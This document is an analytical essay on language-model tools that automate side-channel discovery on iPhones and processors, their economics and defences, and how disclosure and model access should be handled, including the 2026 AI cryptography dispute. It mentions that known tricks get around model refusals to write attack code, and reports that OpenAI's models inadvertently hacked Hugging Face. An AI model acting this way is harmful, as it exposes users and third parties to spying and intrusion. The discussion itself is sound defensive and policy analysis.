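Xu and colleagues tested one of these obstacles by submitting a monitoring app to Apple's App Store. They presented it as an audio player that needed to keep running in the background, and it passed review. They never released it, so nobody downloaded it. The app didn't collect, transmit or store any user data.

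This approval shows that App Store review can let such an app through, but a single case is little evidence of how often that happens. If Apple rejected 19 out of 20 such apps, a single submission would still have a 5% chance of approval. An attacker could also try again after a rejection, so even a strict review might only delay them, unless Apple connected the attempts or closed the developer's account.

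The test was also easier than a real attack because the app sent nothing, so Apple's reviewers had no suspicious traffic to notice. A real spying app has to send its readings, or information derived from them, to the attacker. A bad app can also be caught after release, when users can complain and researchers can examine it, but the test ended before that could happen.

Xu and colleagues also measured whether heavy battery use would reveal the app. On an iPhone 14, it drew about 0.31 watts while collecting traces, compared with more than 1 watt for popular apps such as Spotify and YouTube. They infer that simple checks on power use are unlikely to catch it. That seems reasonable, but they measured the app in the foreground, and the attack depends on an app running in the background. If the app were disguised as a music player and really played music, it would also use extra power.

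Automation doesn't reduce all of these costs equally. A simple way to separate them is:

cost per victim = F / N + d

Here F is the one-off cost of finding channels and training a classifier, N is the number of victims, and d is the cost of getting the app onto each phone and keeping it there. A discovery loop reduces F but not d.

Suppose that automation cuts F from $50,000 to $5,000 and that d is $2, all made-up numbers. With 100,000 victims, the cost per victim falls from $2.50 to $2.05, a saving of 18%. With ten victims, it falls from $5,002 to $502, a saving of 90%. So automation makes the biggest difference to attackers with few victims, who can't spread the cost of research over many people. However, $2 is probably far too low for them, because persuading a particular person to install a particular app can take a lot of effort and may fail.

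Installation is easiest for a developer whose app is already on many phones. In that case d is close to zero, and the developer needs only a reason to want the information and a willingness to break Apple's rules.

### Easier ways to learn the same thing

Even an attack that takes little effort is a poor choice if another method gives the attacker more. Someone who wants to know whether a woman is pregnant could use phishing to trick her into giving up the password to her health app. If it works, the attacker can read her whole history instead of inferring one tap. Spyware, once installed, can copy messages and photographs. A company that wants to profile customers may be able to buy data from tracking code that developers have already put in their apps.

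A side channel reveals much narrower information, and does so less reliably when the event is rare. The attacker also has to get an app installed, and an attacker who can do that might learn more by asking for permission to see the user's location or contacts, since many people would agree.

These comparisons make the objection plausible, but they rest on reasoning about incentives. The SCAgent study did not measure what it would take to get the same information another way. The alternatives also have drawbacks that a side channel avoids. A phishing message can put the victim on guard, a request for permission can be refused, and a data broker may not sell the particular fact that the attacker wants. An unprivileged app asks the user for nothing unusual, so it would suit an attacker who cares more about staying unnoticed than about getting a complete record, especially if the target has already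 refused to be tracked.

### What attackers do with AI now

Reports from late 2026 show attackers quickly adopting AI for ordinary break-ins to computers and accounts. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes a 24 November warning from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-security agency. The NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Many used freely available software that lets AI agents run an attack, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency found these tools fast, thorough and cheap to run at scale, but noisy and therefore easy to detect.

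The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. Three weeks earlier, its chief executive, Richard Horne, had said the risk was growing because attackers can now find and exploit old weaknesses on a huge scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

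Early in the year, Google (2026) reported that attackers were using AI to gather information, write convincing phishing messages and develop malware. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a later case in which attackers used AI agents to plan, build and run a credential-theft campaign in less than six hours. An attacker with stolen logins would not need a side channel.

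Attackers also use AI on new flaws. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker who had an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google believes AI helped develop the exploit. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google may have prevented this by discovering the exploit first.

By November, Google's analysts had found what they believe was the first intrusion run by AI from start to finish. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the system watched for security fixes in widely used software. It compared the code before and after each fix to find the flaw, then wrote and ran an exploit. Data on the attackers' server suggested that French media, entertainment and education websites were targets.

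This system resembles a discovery loop because a model reads a text, identifies a possible weakness, and then tries it. So attackers will evidently set up such automation when they expect it to be worthwhile. But a software fix shows where a flaw was, and an attempted break-in usually gives a clear result. An attacker looking for a side channel has no fix to study and must record many traces before learning whether a signal is useful.

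Automation also produces many exploits that don't work. After developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. According to Otto, most didn't work and were probably written by AI. An attacker still has to find the ones that work, and SCAgent's verifier addresses this problem for side channels.

Neither Otto's account of Google's findings nor Martin's accounts of the NCSC's warnings mentions side channels, so neither reports criminals automating their discovery. This is only weak evidence that attackers have easier options, because investigators usually start from a break-in, a theft or a complaint. An app that reads values available to any app causes none of these, so it could run for a long time without appearing in a report on intrusions.

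### The argument that survives

The evidence doesn't show that automated discovery will soon make spying on phone users cheap for everyone. An attacker who finds a side channel this way still has to get an app onto the target's phone, and most people who want private information probably have easier ways to get it.

Automation does make privacy attacks cheaper for an attacker who already has an app on many phones, employs people with the skills to run a loop like SCAgent, and wants information that users have declined to share. If Apple closes the channels that the attacker relies on, a search for replacements now costs a few dollars in model fees and takes a day or two of recording. Before, the attacker would have needed a specialist to think of new signals, or a keyword search that couldn't find delays. The attacker can also look for revealing events in many more apps than a person would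 have time to explore.

Closing a few known leaks now delays this attacker less than it used to. How much less is uncertain, because nobody has closed the channels SCAgent found and rerun the loop to see how many replacements it finds.

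## Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Apple could run a search like SCAgent's and pay the same few dollars in model fees as a spy would. Xu and colleagues argue that companies should use such searches to audit their systems for leaks continuously, instead of waiting for someone to publish a side channel and then patching that one. An auditor could run the loop on each new version of a phone's software before customers install it, and repeat an attack after a repair to see whether the attack still works.

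Dipta and colleagues make the bolder argument that uGen puts defenders "one step ahead of attackers" without meaningfully improving what attackers can do.

### uGen's claim to favour defenders

Public example code exists for most well-known processor attacks, but each example is written for one chip and one vulnerable program. To test a different machine, an administrator needs an expert to recalibrate and sometimes restructure the code. uGen does much of this work, and it produced working programs on Intel, AMD and ARM chips and for five variants of the vulnerable code that the original attack couldn't handle unchanged. An administrator who learns that a machine leaks can then look for protections, which exist for many well-known attacks.

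But an attacker needs the same recalibration. Dipta and colleagues think uGen won't help attackers much because it writes harmless demonstrations, often fails, and reproduces only known attacks.

The demonstrations are harmless because the tester owns the machine and plants the secret that the program recovers, but they use the same technique as a real attack. To steal anything, an attacker would still have to get code onto the victim's machine and find a program there with a suitable weakness and a secret worth taking. These requirements are a real obstacle, and probably the team's best argument.

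The failure rate is a weaker one. An attacker can practise on their own machine with a planted secret and stop at the first program that works. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The lowest success rate in the tests across the three chips was 60%, for GPT-4o on an attack called Spectre-v1. At that rate, three independent runs would produce at least one working program about 94% of the time and cost roughly $7. The runs may not be independent, since a model could repeat the same mistake each time. But every model succeeded at least twice in five runs on each of the five code variants, so repeated attempts would probably have worked.

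Failures cause more trouble for the defender, who may conclude that a machine is protected when the program is faulty. At a 60% success rate, three attempts in a row would still fail on about 6% of vulnerable machines.

Later models may also fail less often. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, succeeded on Spectre-v1 in 80% to 100% of runs, depending on the chip, while GPT-4o, which is a year older, stayed at 60%. This isn't a clear trend, because the two models come from different companies and scored almost the same on the other attack. But if newer models do make fewer mistakes, an argument based on the mistakes of models from 2024 and 2025 will become weaker.

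Dipta and colleagues expect malware developers to use language models to make these attacks easier. They report that models succeed at most 20% of the time without uGen and up to 90% with it. An improvement that large would probably matter to attackers as well as defenders. The restriction to known attacks limits the harm only on machines whose owners have applied the protections.

### Why finding a leak doesn't close it

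A newly discovered side channel has no ready-made defense, and the signal often comes from something legitimate apps need. For example, an app that downloads films needs to check how much storage is free, and the accurate figure changes whenever another app writes a file.

Delays are harder to hide. When two apps share a graphics chip, one may have to wait while the other uses it. The operating system could hide the wait by making every request take as long as the slowest one, or it could reserve part of the chip for each app. Either would make the phone slower even when nobody is spying.

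Xu and colleagues suggest reducing interference between apps by tracking their resource use separately, releasing updates in batches and giving apps only coarse readings. They report no tests of separate tracking or batching, but they tested two simpler defences.

### Slower updates and added noise

One defence limits how often a reading changes, so that an app gets no extra information by checking it more often. Cutting the rate to what the team considers normal for a benign app had little effect on how accurately the attack recognised apps. Its accuracy on websites fell by nearly six percentage points, which almost tripled the number of errors, but remained above 90%.

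The other defence adds random noise to the readings. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 (a measure of its typical size) cut the attack's accuracy at identifying websites to nearly 30%. This is by far the largest reduction in the study, but random guessing would be right only 1% of the time, so the readings still reveal a lot.

An attacker who wants to learn someone's habits could recover some of the lost accuracy by combining results from repeated visits. Suppose someone visits the same website ten times, the classifier is right 30% of the time, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other 99 sites. The classifier would pick the correct site at least twice about 85% of the time, and any particular wrong site at least twice about 0.2% of the time. Real mistakes would cluster on similar sites, so the attacker's advantage would be smaller.

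An attacker can also average out the noise by taking many readings before the underlying value changes. Averaging n readings with independent noise divides the noise's standard deviation by √n, so 100 readings would reduce it from 0.5 to 0.05. To prevent this, the system would have to return the same noisy value until the next update, which means combining the two defences. Xu and colleagues report results for each defence separately.

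They say that honest apps typically don't need very precise readings, but that noise may harm those that do. The harm would depend on the reading. An app checking whether a film will fit could tolerate an error of several megabytes, while a game that needs smooth graphics couldn't tolerate random pauses. The 0.5 presumably applies to readings rescaled to a common range, since an error of half a byte in free storage would be too small to bother anyone or hide anything.

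Random pauses may be necessary because five of the six most effective new channels are timing signals, which an app measures itself with a clock. The system therefore has to make either the clock or the operation being timed less regular. Randomising the clock worked very well against the browser attack that Cook and colleagues studied, but a phone's music and video apps also need accurate timing.

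### What Apple's earlier repairs achieved

SCAgent recognised apps and websites with at least 90% accuracy without using the channels that earlier studies had reported. Blocking only those channels would therefore not be enough to stop it, though it would let Apple avoid most of these drawbacks. Blocking the 39 new channels too would take more work. Fourteen of them come from two interfaces, which Apple could restrict together, but the other 25 come from 22 different interfaces. The loop may also have missed some channels.

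Apple responded to the earlier attacks with partial repairs, making some readings less precise and updating some less often. Xu and colleagues cite two vulnerability records from 2017 for these changes, so Apple had apparently begun work before the 2018 study appeared. The 2023 team still reached higher accuracy with a different set of counters, and the 2026 team did so again. Apple had restricted particular readings, but the activity behind them still affected others.

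It is unclear how much the repairs slowed attackers down. The counters from 2018 did worse in the 2023 study than in the original study, but much better in the SCAgent experiment. Differences in phones and recording methods could partly explain either result.

Apple requires developers to declare an approved reason for using certain interfaces, but this doesn't close a channel either, because a developer who lies still gets the same data.

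Xu and colleagues reported the new channels to Apple in January 2026. Apple's security team was still examining them when the researchers wrote their paper, which came out in May. Repeating the attack on the current version of the system would show whether Apple has since closed any of them.

### How ordinary bugs compare

Defenders have a clearer path to a fix when AI finds an ordinary software bug. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), published in October, describes five attacks that one of the company's unreleased models built from flaws in browsers and operating systems. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026), Anthropic told the makers about the flaws, and they patched all of them before it published its findings. The attack on Apple's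 Safari browser let a malicious website read data from other sites where the user was signed in, such as email. Apple fixed it in an iPhone update on 29 June. By the time Google released a new version of Chrome on 20 October, it had fixed 62 serious flaws reported by Anthropic.

The Safari repair didn't disrupt legitimate websites, because none of them needed to read a stranger's email. It is harder to close a side channel without disrupting legitimate apps, because they need to check storage and use the graphics chip.

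Even for ordinary bugs, repair has fallen behind discovery. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reports that by 22 May 2026, open-source maintainers had received 1,596 bug reports from an Anthropic model's search and patched 97 of the flaws, or about 6%. Some reports may have been too recent to have been acted on, so the final share could be much higher.

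Large companies have the same problem. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes a recording of a Microsoft meeting in May. Microsoft had early access to the same model, which in April alone had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, the company's collaboration software. A manager said the model was finding bugs faster than Microsoft could patch them. Microsoft concentrated on the critical and important bugs and planned to fix moderate ones later. Its internal documents didn't mention low-severity bugs.

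A side channel would probably rank low in such a queue, since knowing which app is open doesn't let an attacker take over a phone. But ranking flaws one at a time can understate the danger. Vinh Nguyen, an adviser to Anthropic, told ProPublica that an attacker can chain four low-level flaws into a severe one. Microsoft replied that it has long considered chaining when it assesses risk. The 2018 iPhone study showed that weak side channels can also combine into an accurate attack, so a company that dismissed each one as minor could leave a serious leak open.

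Experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* also see repair as the main bottleneck. When Anthropic (2026) launched a programme to support defenders in October, it acknowledged that its partners had found many vulnerabilities but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. It offers free scans to open-source projects and sends engineers to help protect critical infrastructure. More scanning would help defenders less with side channels, because deciding what to change is often harder than finding the leak.

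### Who has the advantage

A defender's benefit from automated discovery depends on both finding and fixing. Suppose an attacker's loop would find a certain set of channels. If the defender finds a share d of them first and closes a share f of those, the share left open is:

1 − d × f

Language models have made it easier to find side channels, but have helped much less with closing them. Suppose one company finds 90% of its channels but closes only 20% of those, while another finds only half but closes 90% of those. The first leaves 82% of its channels open, and the second leaves 55%.

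Apple should find leaks more easily than an outsider. It has the phone's source code and design documents, so it can trace a signal to its cause instead of accepting the language model's explanation. It can also automate tests on unreleased software, whereas outsiders can't easily automate them even on recent releases. Source code is less of an advantage with open-source systems, since attackers can read it too. Attackers also don't need source code to exploit a side channel, because an ordinary app can measure the signal.

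Similar tools may also find the same leaks. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that when one model finds a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic treats this as a reason for defenders to hurry. It also means a company that searches first will probably find much of what an attacker would. Nobody has measured this overlap for side channels.

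Central control helps Apple act on what it finds. It can send one update to every supported iPhone and change the App Store's rules for every developer. Xu and colleagues suggest that reviewers look for apps that repeatedly probe several interfaces, which could catch a spying app even if it used an unknown channel. Their monitoring app passed review, so Apple would have to improve its checks for this to work. A processor maker has less control because its chips run in machines that other companies build and maintain.

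Attackers have the advantage in speed, since they may need only days to replace a closed channel. Closing a channel can require changing how apps share hardware, then testing that legitimate apps still work. From January 2027, Anthropic will give software makers 30 days instead of 90 to fix the more serious flaws it reports before it discloses them, and 45 days for the rest. It makes exceptions for software that is hard to update and for flaws that require changes to a technical specification. Many side channels would also need more time to fix. The SCAgent team reported to Apple at least three months before publishing its paper.

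Defenders gain least on old phones. Once a phone stops receiving updates, its maker can no longer fix the leaks in its operating system, so any new discovery helps only the attacker. Old systems can also be easier to study because they are easier to jailbreak. Apple can still remove a spying app from its store, but an owner who wants the leaks closed has to buy a newer phone on which Apple has fixed them.

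## What to publish, what to withhold and who gets access

Xu and colleagues reported their channels to Apple before publishing, as is common in security research. A private report gives the company that makes the system time to close a leak before attackers read about it. But SCAgent could still search for more channels after Apple closed all 39. Even if the team deleted SCAgent, the commercial language models behind it could help someone write a replacement.

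Researchers and AI companies can withhold the details of a particular leak, the tool that found it, or access to the general ability of the model inside the tool. Notifying the vendor deals only with the leak, whose details can be published once most users have the fix, because they then do little harm. The tool can still find new leaks after the first ones are fixed, so no fix makes it safe to release. Only the company that runs the model can restrict access to the model's ability. If the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, people can run it on their own machines and nobody can withdraw that access.

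### What the SCAgent team released

Xu and colleagues published in May 2026, at least three months after reporting their findings to Apple, which was still examining them. Publishing at that point is defensible, because a vendor could otherwise keep a finding secret by never finishing its examination.

The SCAgent paper's ethics statement says the researchers avoid releasing materials that would let someone use the attack on real people without supervision. But the paper also describes an artifact, the package of files that accompanies a research paper, containing SCAgent itself, its prompt templates and the code that takes the measurements. For each channel, the artifact also records which interface to use, the conditions an app needs and the verifier's verdict.

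These statements are compatible if the team means only that it supplies no finished spying app. An attacker would still have to build and spread an app and record training traces, but most of that is routine. The artifact supplies the measurement method, which would take a specialist to work out.

The team withheld its raw traces because they might contain information about particular devices or apps. Withholding them does little to stop attackers, who can record their own, and protects little private information, since the traces came from the researchers' own phones and test accounts. It hinders outside researchers more, because they might be able to use the traces to check whether drift during recording inflated the results.

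A different split between what was published and what was withheld would have served defenders better. The team could have published the size of its calibration set, the order of its recordings and the accuracy of each of the 39 channels on its own. These details would settle many of the doubts about the study without showing an attacker how to take a measurement. Until Apple had finished its examination, the team could have shared the measurement code only with Apple and with researchers who wanted to repeat the experiments. The drawback is that somebody would have to decide which researchers to trust.

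### A new tool for old attacks

Dipta and colleagues found no new vulnerabilities, so they did not notify any processor makers about uGen. Their two attacks date from 2006 and 2018. The tool itself was new, however, and they released its source code and reference documents.

Those documents supply the knowledge that the models lacked, so they matter more than the code. Dipta and colleagues argue that attackers would have to do a lot more work to turn uGen into a real exploit, but releasing the documents reduces that work. The paper's ethics statement discusses the dual-use problem for the system as a whole and doesn't consider the release of the documents separately.

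The harm is limited because the attacks were already public and the documents work poorly with models other than the one they were written for.

### When the finding affects nobody yet

In 2026, AI companies also had to decide what to publish about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. These cases don't involve side channels, but they are useful here because the companies could restrict both the findings and the models.

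Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes two attacks found mostly by the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. One weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that nobody has deployed. It cuts the work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from an expected 2⁶⁴ or so steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. The other attack speeds up the best known method of breaking a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, that has 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10. Even with the speedup, the method is far too slow to use.

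Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. It then published both papers, code demonstrating the HAWK attack, a benchmark for testing other models, and a record of the model's reasoning about AES. Publication was easy to justify because HAWK was a candidate in a public competition meant to expose weaknesses before anyone relies on a scheme, and no software had to change.

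Sharing the AES attack with outsiders also meant that more people could look for mistakes in it. The model took about a week to find the attack, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

The company ended by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness in cryptography already in use. It expected the answer to need input from academia, government and industry.

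### The December dispute

Governments and companies faced that situation within five months. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies issued a joint statement about discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to them. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the discoveries affect some cryptography in current use but "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to it. The NSA separately urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

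The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). A later article, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November.

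It is still unclear how far the pause went. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports a request to pause, but couldn't establish whether every company complied. On 8 December, the agency disputed reports that it had requested a pause, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies told the government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also tightened security around their most capable models and began adding safeguards to stop commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. There is no mention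 of a pause in the statement.

These measures cover a model's ability to find leaks as well as the leak itself. It makes sense to include internal models, because a company's own use of a model can also cause harm. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### Whether to slow the research itself

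The Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser considers responsible disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use, particularly if people need time to understand it and prepare a response (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But she opposes slowing research. Cryptography earns trust by surviving attempts to break it, so fewer attempts would leave people with less reason to trust it. She also doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories.

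Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as she discloses in her article. This gives her a commercial interest in the subject, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

The best argument for a pause is that adversaries might steal the research, and they can't steal research that nobody has done. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could use stolen research to make progress on breaking encryption. Even a temporary pause could be worthwhile if it lasted until the vulnerable systems had been replaced. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

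But the rest of the internet may take much longer, and a pause at a few American companies wouldn't stop anyone else from looking. The pause would also make it harder for defenders to learn which systems to replace first. Better protection for the findings would guard against theft without depriving defenders of that information, although a spy could still get in.

The government was considering stricter rules, including security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography and limits on what commercial AI users could discover, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, adds that the NSA could see findings first. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that large companies and independent experts argue such controls would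 damage national security.

Secrecy had already caused problems by then. The official statements named no broken algorithm, so people guessed. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes one executive advising people to assume that both main families of web encryption were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which methods the NSA had told operators to remove and inferred that the secret probably concerned one of those families. Much like a side-channel attacker, he drew his conclusion from something published for another purpose.

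Soghoian worries that panic will lead to rushed upgrades, which cost more and can take important systems offline. He also understands that the experts who know the details have promised not to discuss them, so they can't correct the public's guesses.

The cryptography dispute is an imperfect guide to side channels. Operators can replace a weak cryptographic method with a post-quantum one, but Apple can't replace shared storage with something that apps don't share. Discovering a side channel therefore helps defenders less. Goldwasser's doubt about containment also applies more strongly, because far more people could repeat the search. SCAgent's search for channels cost less than $2, while each of Anthropic's two July results cost about $100,000 in model use.

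### Publishing at once or waiting

Full publication lets other researchers check a result and lets every company with a similar product look for the same leak. It also makes the problem harder for a vendor to ignore. If the finding affects no deployed system, as with HAWK, there is little reason to delay publication.

If a leak on a phone is published before it is fixed, an attacker can use it that day, but the owner can't change how the operating system shares the phone's storage or graphics chip. The owner can delete suspicious apps, but a spying app that looks like an audio player won't seem suspicious.

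Delaying publication gives the vendor time to fix a leak before the details are public, but this works only if the vendor uses the time. Because side channels are slow to fix, a fixed deadline may mean the details come out while the leak is still open, as probably happened with SCAgent. However, the vendor has less reason to hurry if there is no deadline.

Waiting also does less good if somebody else finds the leak in the meantime. Suppose other people would find it after m days on average, with the same chance on each day. The probability that at least one of them finds it during a delay of T days is:

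1 − e^(−T/m)

If m, the average time before someone else finds the leak, is two years, the chance that they find it during a 90-day delay is about 12%. If automated searches cut m to six months, the chance rises to 39%. Shortening the delay to 30 days lowers it to 15%. These values of m are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for side channels. The calculation still shows why automated searches favour shorter deadlines, even though side channels often need longer ones.

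A fix can also reveal the leak. Google's analysts have described attackers who used an AI system to find a flaw by comparing the software before and after it was repaired. If Apple restricts a reading, anyone who notices the change learns that the reading was probably useful, and phones without the update remain exposed. Researchers can reduce the risk by publishing in stages. They can first describe the kind of signal and how much it reveals, then add the exact measurement after the vendor has acted.

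### Keeping the tool back

The reason to withhold a tool is that it can find new leaks after the old ones are fixed. A vendor could get a copy of the tool, while the public gets a paper describing what it found.

A paper with enough detail for other scientists to evaluate often lets a competent team imitate the work. Xu and colleagues publish pseudocode for their discovery loop, and its general design was already in use elsewhere. Withholding the program would delay such a team somewhat. It would delay small phone makers and independent researchers more, because they have fewer people to rebuild it. These groups could use the program to find leaks that a large vendor had overlooked or preferred not to discuss.

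Withholding uGen's reference documents would achieve more than withholding a loop, because the documents contain expert knowledge that is harder to recreate. SCAgent's measurement code is specific to particular leaks, so the team could release it once Apple has closed them, whatever the team decides about the rest of the program.

### Vetted access to capable models

With vetted access, an AI company checks who someone is and what they intend to do before letting them use a powerful model or relaxing its safeguards. Microsoft's early use of Claude Mythos Preview gave a defender a head start, and Anthropic's October programme offers defenders scans and engineers. The clearances under discussion at the NSA would be a much stricter form of vetting, with the government deciding who qualifies.

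uGen shows why honest researchers might want such a scheme. Commercial providers forbid the creation of malicious code, which Dipta and colleagues interpret as leaving room for controlled security research. They stated their purpose openly and didn't try to trick the models. They report that some models nevertheless refuse to write working attack code and give only an outline, and that known tricks can get around such refusals. A refusal of this kind stops people who follow the rules and may not stop those who don't. If a provider had checked the researchers first, it could have let the model help them while keeping the refusal for everyone else.

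Restricting the newest models would have a limited effect, mainly because cheap and open models would remain available. The openly released Qwen3-Coder matched or beat GPT-4o on both of uGen's attacks on all three processors, and it cost the least of the three models tested. SCAgent's search needed no special permission and worked even with the older GPT-4o, which would also remain available. Attackers already use open models and illegally resold access to commercial ones, and the restrictions wouldn't remove either option.

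Some open models work better than others, however. Dipta and colleagues also tried versions of DeepSeek and LLaMA, which often failed to use uGen's tools correctly. Their test covered attacks that people already understood, whereas finding the HAWK weakness took a frontier model and about $100,000. An access rule could therefore delay similar work by an attacker until an open model caught up. For a search that costs a few dollars and already works with older models, an access rule comes too late to prevent much.

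Providers would also struggle to recognise the requests. Someone who asks why a storage reading changes, or why a graphics request is sometimes slow, could be planning an attack or trying to fix a sluggish app. A filter strict enough to catch the attacker would inconvenience many ordinary developers.

Vetting can exclude useful people. SCAgent comes from researchers at universities in Singapore and China, and uGen mostly from researchers working in Germany, Spain or the United States. The NSA's proposals concern cryptography, but if the government extended a clearance requirement to side-channel research, the researchers who reported 39 side channels to Apple would probably not qualify.
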